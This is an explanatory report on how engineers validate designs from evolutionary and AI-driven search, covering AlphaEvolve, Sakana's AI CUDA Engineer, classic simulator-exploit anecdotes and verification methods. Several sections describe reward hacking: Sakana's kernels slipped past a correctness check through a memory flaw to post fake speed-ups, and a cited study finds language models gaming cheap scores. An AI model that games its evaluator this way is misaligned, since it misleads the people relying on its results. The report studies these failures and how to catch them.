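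Google DeepMind also reports better rules for Spanner, Google's database system. A database often writes the same data to storage several times as it reorganises its files. The new rules cut the ratio of data written to data saved by 20%, so if saving 1 GB used to cause 10 GB of writing, it would now cause 8 GB. Google DeepMind also reports that ideas from AlphaEvolve for compilers, which translate code into a form that machines can run, cut the storage taken up by software by nearly 9%. The post doesn't describe the tests behind either figure.

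Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes 16 organisations that have used it. FM Logistic reports a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routes, which saves its staff over 15,000 km of travel. Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Infineon, however, describes "initial experiments", and Kinaxis gives results from early testing on benchmark data, so neither is a documented production case.

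The Dutch retailer Coolblue explains its score more fully than most. It wanted better 28-day demand forecasts but also needed the first week to be accurate, so the score combined both periods. The score also strictly penalised forecasts that were too low, because Coolblue didn't want to run out of stock. A director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

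These customers are a second source of evidence, but Google chose which ones to quote. Google DeepMind's post in May reported a 10% gain in accuracy for the advertising company WPP, while WPP's lead data scientist put the gain at 5–10% in the July post, depending on the use. Neither post mentions a result that Google or a customer had to withdraw.

Google discusses failure more openly in its instructions to customers. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may exploit errors in an evaluator or ignore a constraint. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what it is meant to measure. For example, a program that gains 10 points by breaking a delivery limit and loses only 5 as a penalty still raises its score by 5. Google Cloud advises customers to increase such penalties, hide the scoring code from the language model and check the winning programs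 on held-out data.

Writing a good evaluator can also take much longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards to guide it towards valid solutions. Google's claims that a search took days instead of months may leave out this work. The ST5 antenna designers' estimate of their labour probably left out similar work.

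### Which results can outsiders check?

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are easier to confirm than its savings in data centres. The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices. The ordinary method uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49 when applied twice. Novikov and colleagues report a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers.

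The developers published the method, so anyone can multiply out its terms and check the product. Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, reports that a separate paper confirmed a 48-multiplication method using only rational numbers.

Even in mathematics, an evaluator might accept a method that is only nearly right, because computers usually store decimals with small rounding errors. Novikov and colleagues avoided this by rounding every number in a candidate's method to the nearest whole number or half before testing it, so that a method that worked only approximately would fail.

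Small errors in the evaluator matter because the improvements can be tiny. One of the records AlphaEvolve broke went from 0.380926 to 0.380924. If the evaluator is off by 0.00001, a program could appear to break the record without finding anything new. Google Cloud lists rounding errors among the weaknesses its system may exploit.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator, which the user typically supplies, as the fitness function. Selection can therefore favour any error in the evaluator, as it favoured the errors in a robot simulator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) suggests slightly lowering the score of numerically unstable results. It also puts designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" first among the tasks left to the mathematician, who must still prove any general theorem.

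Georgiev, Tao, Gómez-Serrano and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the system rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system from other researchers that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

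This is good evidence that the method works outside Google, but it doesn't confirm the gains in Google's data centres. Only Google can measure those, and the figures for Borg, Gemini and Spanner still come from its own reports.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI made its work much easier for others to check. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A language model translates an operation written in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, into a CUDA kernel. The system then uses evolutionary search to look for faster versions of the kernel.

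In each round, several language models generate four new kernels. Their prompts include up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest to show which changes helped. Some prompts call for combining the strengths of several kernels, which serves as crossover. The evaluator should reject any kernel whose output doesn't match PyTorch's, and the search then favours the fastest of the rest.

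Sakana's team tested the system on the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark created by other researchers. They compared the evolved kernels with ordinary PyTorch and with PyTorch optimised by its own compiler. A speed-up of 2 means the evolved kernel took half as long.

| Result as first reported | Compared with ordinary PyTorch | Compared with compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a kernel at least as fast | 186 of 250 | 149 of 250 |
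| Median speed-up on those tasks | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| Median speed-up on all tasks | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| Median speed-up on complete neural networks | 1.29 | 0.92 |

The median speedups in the table were much lower than the 10 to 100 times in the announcement, which applied only to some operations. For complete networks, the typical evolved version was slightly slower than compiled PyTorch.

Lange and colleagues released more than 30,000 kernels with their timings, and about 17,500 of the kernels were marked as correct. Users on X soon tried some of them, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, said the original code had a subtle error.

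Another user, main_horse, found that the search had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. Some kernels had avoided the correctness check, so they could score well even if their answers were wrong. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to a system marking its own homework. The flaw is similar to GenProg's loopholes, except that here the score also rewarded speed.

That combination can produce very large false gains. Suppose PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds for a calculation and a good kernel takes 6.6, a speed-up of about 1.5. A kernel that skips nearly all the work might finish in 0.1 milliseconds, a speed-up of 100. If the evaluator doesn't reject it, selection will strongly favour it over the good kernel. The largest speed-ups therefore most needed checking.

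The median is less sensitive to a few absurd results. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, gives Ha's preliminary corrected estimate as "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That would be a speed-up of 1.1 to 2, which includes the original median of 1.52. The discovery disproved the headline claim, but the system may still have produced many useful kernels.

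### What Sakana corrected

Sakana acknowledged the problem within four days of the report's date. In its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the exploit worked "in a number of cases". Lange and colleagues later amended their report to say "a small percentage of cases". Both phrases could describe the same number, but the second makes the exploit sound rarer. In the amended report, they credit main_horse and say they had strengthened the evaluation code, but they still claim speed-ups of 50 times or more for some operations in the abstract.

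Sakana's team writes that it had checked its best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for code that exploited the tests. The team also knew that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had removed trivial and abnormal tasks from the KernelBench benchmark before using it. Sakana kept all the tasks so that its results would be comparable with earlier ones.

Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), is a more thorough correction. It shows kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, about the size of the largest gains first announced. The paper introduces a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under more varied conditions. It also covers the backward pass, a training calculation that the first study left out.

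Sakana AI has replaced the original announcement on its web page with the abstract of its revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. According to the abstract, the new kernels outperform PyTorch in practical applications, but it doesn't give the margin. The revised system also uses language models to screen out incorrect kernels before the hardware tests. This may save time, but language models can miss errors, so the hardware tests still matter.

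At least one other group shared Sakana's concern about this kind of failure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by three leading language models to improve graphics kernels and other algorithms. The models could see only a score that took little computation, while the researchers judged the results on held-out tasks. The study describes reward hacking as a central failure mode of such systems.

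### Evaluator, review and reversibility

Google and Sakana gave their searches different amounts of freedom. Google's rules for Borg and matrix multiplication could only choose among valid options, so a mistake could waste time or capacity but couldn't produce a wrong answer. Sakana's search rewrote the calculation, which left the correctness check as the main protection against a fast but incorrect kernel. Google's attention code carried a similar risk, and Google added an expert review that covered all possible inputs.

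Google also had a stronger reason to find mistakes before deployment, because a bad scheduler would harm its own data centres. Sakana was publishing benchmark results, and a false speed-up would do it little harm until someone else tried the kernel.

A mistake in software is usually easier to undo than one in hardware. Google could probably restore the old version of a short scheduling rule quickly, but it can't change a circuit in a chip it has already made. Sakana could correct its paper and web page, but it couldn't recall copies of its kernels. It had suggested using the collection to train other models, so a model might have learned from a bad kernel marked as correct.

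These two cases don't show whether Google's search was less prone to exploits than Sakana's. Google's engineers had no obligation to report any false winners they caught before deployment. Sakana's developers missed a flaw that an outsider found within days, which was possible only because Sakana had released the kernels. Google published its scheduling rule without the simulator or the workloads, so outsiders can't repeat the test that the rule passed.

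## Engineers' testimony: designs that scored well and were useless

Outsiders could check Sakana's kernels because the company had released them. Most searches that go wrong leave no public record. Lehman and colleagues set out to record accounts of such failures in the 2018 collection that includes GenProg's empty list and deleted answer files.

The organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 stories from 90 submissions. The stories cover the work of over 50 researchers, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The collection later appeared in a journal. Four of the stories concern engineering or applied science. They involve aircraft brakes, a lens, carbon structures and a map of underground rock, and nobody put any of these designs into use.

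### A wrong score or a wrong simulator

Lehman and colleagues sort their stories into four groups. Two cover failures, one from misspecified fitness functions and the other from exploited bugs in software or hardware, including simulators. The other two contain valid designs that exceeded expectations and results that resemble biology.

Karl Sims met both kinds of failure in 1994 while evolving simulated creatures made of blocks. On land, he scored them by their average speed over ten seconds and got tall, rigid towers that fell over. A falling tower does move fast, so the physics was right, and Sims changed the test to let each creature settle before its movement counted. In water, some creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The simulator needed fixing because its errors in calculating fast movements added up to free energy.

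The two kinds of failure aren't always so easy to tell apart, as the carbon case shows.

### The aircraft brakes

Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, wanted many versions of one program, each of which would fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote could mask individual failures. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes his test problem, a system for stopping aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a program sets the brake pressure every 10 metres.

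The program had to stop the aircraft within 335 metres, keep the force in the cable below 360 kilonewtons, and keep the pilot's deceleration to no more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity. A further limit protected the aircraft's structure. The simulator ran 25 test landings and added penalty points when the program broke these limits, so a program that never broke them scored zero.

Feldt expected a long search, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. In their account, the programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

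The table shows how such an overflow could affect a score. Apart from the 360 kN limit, the details are invented. The computer stores the force in units of 10 newtons, as a whole number between 0 and 65,535, and starts again from 0 above that. The score loses 800 points if the recorded force is over the limit. Otherwise it loses up to 30 points, in proportion to the recorded force.

| Actual force | In units of 10 newtons | Number stored | Force recorded | Penalty |
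|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kN | 30,000 | 30,000 | 300 kN | 25 |
| 400 kN | 40,000 | 40,000 | 400 kN | 800 |
| 655.36 kN | 65,536 | 0 | 0 kN | 0 |
| 700 kN | 70,000 | 4,464 | 44.64 kN | 3.7 |

Over 25 landings, a safe program that always peaks at 300 kN gets 625 penalty points, while one that always reaches 655.36 kN gets none, although it would probably wreck the aircraft.

Feldt (2002) gives a different cause in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*. He writes that the programs returned "not-a-number", a value that computers use for the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. In most programming languages, checking whether not-a-number is greater than 360 gives the answer "no". Rules that add a penalty when the force exceeds 360 or when the aircraft stops too late would therefore add nothing.

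The 2002 version fits the original experiment better. The programs used floating-point numbers and the simulator ran in Java, where a floating-point number that grows too large becomes "infinity", not zero. A braking force of zero would also have let the aircraft run past 335 metres, which was penalised separately. But subtracting infinity from infinity gives not-a-number, so an enormous force may still have led to the problem.

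Feldt noticed during the search that success came too easily, and he found the fault by tracing one simulated landing. The simulator's programmers had apparently assumed that a brake controller would always return a sensible number. He fixed the fault, reviewed the rest of the simulator and restarted the experiment. The published results show how hard the task was. Each of 80 runs bred 1,000 programs for 200 generations, and the best program still failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings. The average program failed on about 1,300.

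The vote would not have protected against the original fault, because all the versions came from the same simulator and could have shared an exploit. In 1998, Feldt called the evaluation software a "single point of failure" and wrote that it must be free of errors, but he didn't mention the error he had found.

### The 23-metre lens

At the International Lens Design Conference in 1990, experts competed to design a "monochromatic quartet", a system of four lenses for light of one wavelength. They tried to minimise the blur spot, the small patch over which the system spreads the light from a single point. People in the field thought the best entries could not be beaten.

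In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (2007), Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues tried two evolutionary algorithms on the same problem, combining each with a conventional search that refined the designs.

| Design | Blur spot |
|---|---|
| Best contest entry | 0.00218 mm |
| Best contest entry of a second type | 0.00250 mm |
| Evolved with the first algorithm, 23 metres long | 0.00167 mm |
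| Evolved with the second algorithm | 0.00393 mm |

Lehman and colleagues write that the winning lens system met the formal specification but contained a lens over 20 metres thick. The specification did not require the system to be small enough to make and use. The other evolved system was of ordinary size, judging by its drawing, but would have finished only mid-table in the contest.

The designers noticed the lens's length when they examined the result, and put it on a slide with an exclamation mark. In the written entry for the same award, Gagné and colleagues claim that their lens is significantly better than the contest's but don't mention its length.

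Lehman and colleagues also say that the evolved lens beat the contest designs "by a factor of two", but the slides give an improvement of 23%. The larger figure may come from another lens, described in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005). That lens is less famous but more useful to an engineer, because nothing about it is obviously absurd.

The second lens was for a real imaging system. Experts at Canada's National Optics Institute had designed a lens for it in about 40 hours, the most the client would pay for. The specification limited the length to 44 mm, so the search couldn't produce another giant lens. The evolved lens met the specification, and its blur spot was a little over half the size of that from the experts' lens.

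Simon Thibault, an optical designer who worked with the evolutionary group, led an analysis of what would happen if a factory made both lenses. A computer simulated 20 copies of each, with small random errors in properties such as the thickness and position of the glass.

| Effect of manufacturing errors | Experts' lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in blur | 300% | 850% |
| Increase from the single most harmful error | 109% | 1,500% |
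| Blur size that half the copies stay below | 25 µm | 34 µm |
| Blur size that 90% of the copies stay below | 32 µm | 63 µm |

The evolved lens lost its advantage before anyone ground any glass. With only 20 copies, the last row depends heavily on the two or three worst ones, but the difference is in the same direction in the other rows. The fitness function had no term for sensitivity to errors, whereas the ST5 antenna designers had scored each candidate with small random changes to its wire. Thibault and colleagues explain that an experienced designer discards delicate shapes partly by feel, which is hard to turn into a formula. They suggest including manufacturing tolerances in the score.

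More recent work gives engineers several designs to choose from, so they can apply such judgement afterwards. Botari, Bäck and colleagues (2026) group lenses by their glass and which way their surfaces curve, and search for good designs of different kinds. Their best design was slightly worse than a fine-tuned reference lens, but someone who cares about cost or ease of manufacture may prefer one of the alternatives.

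### Carbon atoms and underground rocks

William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy structure similar to the buckyball, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms. The search scored each structure by its energy, calculated with the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. It found a low-energy solution that put all the atoms at a single point.

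A toy model shows how this can happen. It gives a structure one point for every pair of atoms no further apart than the length of a chemical bond. A buckyball has 60 atoms and 90 bonds, so it scores 90. If all 60 atoms are in the same place, every pair counts and the score is 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770. The physicists' model was certainly better than this, but it too gave a very good score to an arrangement that can't exist.

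When the physicists saw the results, they asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The model lacked the rule that two atoms can't occupy the same place, which was so obvious to the physicists that they hadn't checked for it. They corrected the model, but the next search produced structures that broke another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions, but it could equally count as a simulator exploit, because the same model simulated the atoms and scored them.

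The underground layouts come from a problem in which geologists set off controlled explosions, record the echoes, and try to work out what rocks lie below. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues evolved possible layouts and scored them with a standard geological criterion based on how the waves align. Some layouts scored very well, but a seismic expert who looked at them saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The expert said that no one with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could take them for a solution.

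The score could not rule out the strange layouts because different arrangements of rock can produce the same echo. If sound travels at 2,000 metres a second, it takes one second to reach a boundary 1,000 metres down and return. At 3,000 metres a second, it takes the same time for a boundary at 1,500 metres. A real survey records many echoes, which exclude some layouts but not all the strange ones. The fitness function also left out what geologists know about how rock is usually arranged. The expert found the failure when reviewing the results, before anyone had relied on them.

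Schoenauer and his co-authors published this work in *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999), whose title presents the failure as useful.

### How far to trust the stories

One well-described case is enough to show that a search can exploit a bad number in a simulator, and most of the stories explain how the failure arose. They are also firsthand accounts, since Feldt, Punch, Schoenauer and all four lens designers are among the collection's co-authors.

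Even so, some details changed in the retelling. The runway in Feldt's 1998 paper became an aircraft carrier in the collection, not-a-number became a zero, and the 23% figure for the lens became a factor of two. The collection also repeats the exaggerated claim that Thompson's tone discriminator worked only at the laboratory's temperature. Lehman and colleagues call their stories fact-checked, but evidently nobody compared every detail with the older papers. The main point of each story held up better. Feldt's accounts of 2002 and 2018 agree that a faulty simulator gave useless programs excellent scores, and that he caught the problem during the search.

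The four cases are not equally well documented. The lens designers recorded the 23 metres in 2007, and Feldt described his fault in 2002, a few years after it happened. The expert's verdict on the underground layouts comes from the 1999 paper. The collection gives no earlier record for the carbon story, and people may have embellished the neat exchange between the physicists and the programmers as they retold it.

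These accounts don't give a failure rate. The ninety submissions could have come from 500 projects or 50,000, and researchers whose searches ran smoothly had nothing to send in. The organisers then picked the most striking stories, and people had a reason to offer good ones because they might become co-authors. A lens that is slightly too hard to make is less memorable than one longer than a bus, though it may be a much more common problem. Lehman and colleagues rely on their experience as well as their examples when they conclude that surprise is common in this kind of work. They propose a survey of practitioners, which would give a better estimate but would still depend on what people remember and choose to report.

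They explain more convincingly why ordinary papers omit the failures. By convention, researchers report the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. Feldt's 1998 paper follows this convention. In 2002, he quoted Peter Bentley, another researcher in the field, as complaining that such bugs "are never reported in any publication".

A surprising result can also be correct or useful. In one of the collected stories, Babak Hodjat's team evolved a program that seemed too short to do its job. They suspected an exploit, tested it on every possible input and found that it was correct. Bentley evolved table designs, scoring them on a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. Someone built one, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades.

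### Using the search to find mistakes

Lehman and colleagues argue that exploits are useful because they reveal simulator faults that would otherwise remain. They also think that a ridiculous design can make experts state requirements they had taken for granted. Feldt's simulator supports the first claim, since other researchers in his department had used it before he found the fault.

A slow search can also reveal a bug. When David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm, the search suddenly took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor. The evolved controllers had worked around this by whipping the elbow back and forth to swing the whole robot towards its target.

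However, a search for high scores only partly tests a simulator. It tends to find bugs that help some candidate, while a bug that unfairly penalises a good design may just remove that design from the population. Someone also has to examine the results, and Feldt stresses that a person, not the algorithm, had to trace the fault in his simulator.

Feldt designed a software-testing tool around this division of labour. It searches for tests that make a program behave in ways its earlier tests have not shown, then presents each test and the program's response to the developer. If the developer decides the response is right, the test becomes part of the program's specification. For example, a tool like this might try to withdraw a negative amount from a bank account, and a developer who had never considered that case would have to decide what should happen. Feldt built a prototype and reported,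 in his own case study, that it found varied tests that meant something to the developer. Lehman and colleagues write that later researchers counted his work among the important early contributions to search-based software engineering, which applies search methods such as evolution to programming problems.

Feldt had also proposed using evolved programs to question requirements before people write the real software. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, evolved 400 brake controllers and mapped which of 10,000 landings most of them failed. Many controllers slowed light, fast aircraft slightly too sharply. Some did better on this but were worse at stopping heavy aircraft in time, which suggested a trade-off the client would have to settle. Other failures clustered around particular weights and speeds, because the original specification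 gave the maximum force on the aircraft's hook only at certain points. An engineer could ask the client whether that was intended.

None of the 400 programs broke the limit on cable force, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. Accepting this without further tests would be risky, because the simulator left out the aircraft's oscillation on the stretching tape. The force on a real cable could peak higher than in any simulated landing.

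Feldt pointed to other limits. Few projects have a simulator at such an early stage, and building one may cost more than the information is worth. The evolved programs might also do badly on landings that a human programmer would handle easily. His controllers had no memory, so some of the difficulty on his map may have come from that restriction and not from the task. In his thesis summary, Feldt concluded that the evolved controllers had little potential as real fault-tolerant software but could help engineers explore the requirements.

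## Validation methods: what practitioners recommend and what tests of them show

Engineers can build some checks on an evolved design into its score, run others after the search, and continue a few once the design is in use. The evidence for these methods varies a lot, and each method misses some kind of failure.

### Margins and noise in the score

The easiest safeguard is to set a target slightly above what the job requires. The ST5 designers set their gain target this way and also allowed for errors in the wire, and their measurements matched the simulation closely. The designers of the evolved lens made no such allowance, and their lens lost its advantage in a simulated production run.

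A margin has to be larger than it first seems, because selection favours designs that the simulator overrates. If 50 antennas are equally good and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.25 dB, the top-scoring antenna will look about 0.56 dB better than it is, on average, which would use up a margin of 0.5 dB. Hornby's group had this problem with AIBO gaits that scored well by luck, and dealt with it by testing the survivors again.

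Margins and noise guard only against failures in what the score measures. The first ST5 antenna was scored between 40 and 80 degrees, so adding a margin in that range could not have revealed its dead spot overhead. Jakobi also found that a controller can come to depend on noise if every trial contains it.

### Scoring across the operating envelope

Engineers can also score designs under the conditions in which they will be used. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (2004), Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues credit Horrocks as the first to average a circuit's score over many manufacturing variations. Thompson's plan to score circuits on several chips uses the same approach. Garvie's circuits are good evidence for it, because they worked in both halves of a chip only after evolving in both.

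The average result can be good even if one chip is bad, so an engineer who needs every unit to work should give extra weight to the worst results, as Garvie's group did in its robot trials.

The main objection to testing candidates across many chips and operating conditions is the time it takes. At five seconds per test, testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Ten chips, five temperatures and three supply voltages make 150 combinations, and testing every candidate in all of them, one after another, would take about six years.

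| What the engineer tests | Total time |
|---|---|
| Every candidate once, on one chip | 14.5 days |
| Every candidate in all 150 combinations, one after another | 5.9 years |
| The same, with the ten chips running in parallel | 7 months |
| Every candidate once, plus the best of each generation in all 150 | 58 days |
| Every candidate once, plus the final 50 in all 150 | 14.9 days |

These figures assume that the temperature changes instantly. If the engineer tests a whole generation at one temperature before moving to the next, each generation needs four changes, or 20,000 in all. At ten minutes each, the changes would add more than four months.

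Testing only the final population takes far less work. It can expose a bad final design but can't steer the search away from one, so the engineer may end up with 50 circuits that all fail in the cold. The risk depends on how fragile the circuits are. Stoica's group, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, evolved logic circuits under normal conditions and checked them afterwards. Most still worked with the supply voltage 10% too high or too low and over a temperature range from -20 to 200 °C. The group found it convenient to leave the wider tests until the end.

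Scoring every candidate over its complete operating range may take too much work for equipment that has to pass formal qualification. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000), in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, judged it practical only in simple cases, especially for space and military qualification.

### Gates that failed in ways nobody had listed

The JPL group also found that even the simplest circuits can fail for reasons other than temperature and voltage. It evolved logic gates, which take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and produce one output. Stoica and colleagues describe three that passed the tests used during the search but failed later ones.

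An OR gate should output 1 if either input is 1. The search had tried all four input combinations, but in only one order, starting with 00, so the output had to rise once and never had to fall. When the researchers tried other orders, the output fell very slowly. Six changes of input should change an OR gate's output, from 00 to each of the other three combinations and back. The group now covers all six with a sequence of seven inputs, such as 00, 10, 00, 01, 00, 11, 00.

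An evolved AND gate worked well when its output fed a fixed capacitor, but its output voltage degraded when it fed a copy of the same gate. That would make it nearly useless, since logic gates have to drive other gates. The search had connected the inputs to the transistors' current-carrying terminals instead of their control terminals, which draw almost no current.

A NAND gate gave correct outputs when its inputs changed within microseconds but wrong ones when the researchers simulated it over seconds. Several of the group's circuits worked only if their inputs switched before stored charge drained away. Human designers take for granted that a gate should also work when its inputs stay constant. The researchers found this fault in simulation, not in a manufactured chip.

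Testing every change of output, loading the gate with a copy of itself, and running some tests for much longer are simple remedies once someone knows the problem, but each came from a failure. *Evolving circuits in seconds* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2002), an earlier JPL paper, had reported problems when the fitness function did not fully reflect what the user wanted.

### From simulation to a manufactured chip

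The group then evolved a more unusual gate in simulation and had it manufactured. It acts as a NAND gate at one of two supply voltages, 1.8 and 3.3 volts, and as a NOR gate at the other. NAND and NOR gates both output 1 when both inputs are 0, and 0 when both inputs are 1. When the inputs differ, a NAND gate outputs 1 and a NOR gate outputs 0.

The search typically used 40 candidates and 400 generations. Circuits began with three or four transistors and could grow to 30 components. To avoid the earlier failures, the researchers tested every input change that should alter the output, allowed inputs to connect only to control terminals, and extended each simulation to 1.5 seconds. They waited until after the search to test the gate with a copy of itself as the load, because that test took longer.

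*Silicon validation of evolution-designed circuits* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2003) is presented as the first report of circuits evolved in simulation and then made in silicon. The evolved circuit had six transistors and was more compact than a NAND gate and a NOR gate joined by a switch. On the manufactured chip, it responded to all the input sequences much as it had in simulation.

The gate is good evidence that a simulated search can produce a novel circuit that works when built. But it is only one small gate, and it is slow for a logic chip. It ran at up to 1 MHz with a light load, though this was much faster than the 1 kHz used in the search. The design would also need care in a product, because a large enough drop in the supply voltage would turn one logic function into the other.

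### Scoring in the simulator and on the chip

A circuit that works in a simulator may fail on a chip, and the reverse is also common. JPL addressed this with mixtrinsic evolution, which combines evolution in simulation (extrinsic) and in hardware (intrinsic) in one search. In the combined version, the computer scores every candidate both ways and averages the results. In the complementary version, it randomly assigns each candidate to the simulator or the chip.

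Stoica and colleagues tried both versions on a field-programmable transistor array, a chip with switches that connect individual transistors. Each run tried to evolve an AND gate, using 30 candidates and 30 generations.

| Where the search scored candidates | Runs | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | About 20 | The highest-scoring circuit failed on the chip, but another of the best ones worked |
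| Chip only | About 20 | The circuit they describe worked on the chip but failed in the simulator |
| Both, with the scores averaged | 5 | The best circuits behaved similarly in both |
| One or the other, with equal chances | 5 | The best circuits behaved similarly in both |

Averaging scores from the simulator and the chip has the same weakness as averaging across chips. A circuit that scores 1.0 in the simulator and 0.6 on the chip averages 0.8, so it beats one that scores 0.75 in both. Randomly assigning each candidate to the simulator or the chip, with equal probability, requires only one test per candidate. A circuit that works only in the simulator may be tested there at first, but the chance that it and its descendants are tested only there for five generations in a row is 1 in 32.

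In preliminary experiments, the group also reversed the method and rewarded circuits that did well on the chip and badly in the simulator. The search produced circuits that worked only on the chip. This supports the explanation that selection, rather than luck, made the other circuits behave alike on the chip and in the simulator.

The greatest practical benefit is that engineers can simulate the finished circuit under conditions they never tried on the chip. Thompson and Layzell learned a good deal about the tone discriminator by probing the chip itself, so Stoica and colleagues overstate the case when they call such simulation the only way to have confidence in evolved hardware. The accuracy of a simulation at 200 °C also depends on how well it models transistors at that temperature.

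Ten successful mixed runs on one kind of gate are limited evidence, and the method can't find a fault that both tests miss. If the simulator and the chip both receive inputs that change within microseconds, a gate that fails over seconds will pass both tests. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux's transferability approach to robots has a similar aim and uses far fewer physical tests, but it too learns only from the behaviour those tests measure.

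### Held-out tests and expert inspection

After the search, the engineer can test the best design on equipment that was not used to score it. Whitley's pulse generator and Layzell's oscillators did badly in such tests. These tests are cheap and very good at exposing designs that depend on one piece of hardware.

If a circuit works on ten fresh chips chosen at random, the failure rate across all such chips could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that fewer than 1% would fail, the circuit must work on about 300 fresh chips in a row.

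Stoica and colleagues found that some circuits looked good in the rapid series of tests during a search but did worse when tested alone with steady inputs. One cause is leftover electric charge, which also distorted scores in Garvie's experiments. An engineer should therefore also test the winning circuit alone, after switching the chip off for a while.

Engineers can also hold out a simulator, evolving a design with one model and checking it with another. The JPL group evolved its NAND/NOR gate with a simplified model of the manufacturing process, then checked the result with the manufacturer's complete model. It also checked the design for a second manufacturing process. Checking with the complete model guards against errors in the simplified one, but it can miss errors in any assumptions the two share.

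Expert inspection takes little effort and can reveal a requirement missing from the tests, as it did with the 23-metre lens and the impossible rock layouts. It can also find subtler faults. Someone who read the diagram of JPL's AND gate could have seen that its inputs went to the wrong terminals and predicted that it would struggle to drive another gate.

The evidence for inspection consists almost entirely of such cases, so the share of faults an expert would notice is unknown. Inspection also works badly on designs that experts can't follow. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that evolved circuits are notoriously hard to explain, though they suggest that circuits closer to being ready for manufacture might be easier to understand.

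### Proving that a circuit is correct

For some digital circuits, a computer can prove that the output is correct for every possible input without trying each one. Zdenek Vasicek and Lukas Sekanina, at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, used this kind of proof in the fitness function. Their method, described in *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware* (2011), starts with a working circuit and uses evolution to reduce the number of gates.

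The check takes three steps:

1. The program gives the original circuit and the candidate the same inputs, and compares each pair of outputs with a gate that produces 1 only if they differ.
2. It translates the whole arrangement into a logical formula. An AND gate, for example, becomes three rules: if both inputs are 1, so is the output; if the output is 1, so is the first input; and if the output is 1, so is the second.
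3. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, searches for an input that makes any of the comparison gates produce 1.

If the solver finds such an input, the candidate is wrong and gets the worst score. If it proves that none exists, the candidate is correct for every input and is scored only on how many gates it uses.

For example, a circuit can compute "(a and b) or (a and c)" with three gates. The candidate "a and (b or c)" computes the same function with two, so the solver finds no difference. The candidate "a" uses no gates, but the solver rejects it because it gives the wrong answer when a is 1 and b and c are both 0. It is correct for the other seven possible inputs, so a test that omitted that input would have passed it.

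The benefit grows quickly with the number of inputs, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Vasicek and Sekanina timed both methods on circuits that compute whether their input has an odd or even number of 1s.

| Inputs | Gates at the start | Time to test every input | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69 | 0.04 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 20 | 125 | 5.2 ms | 0.78 ms |
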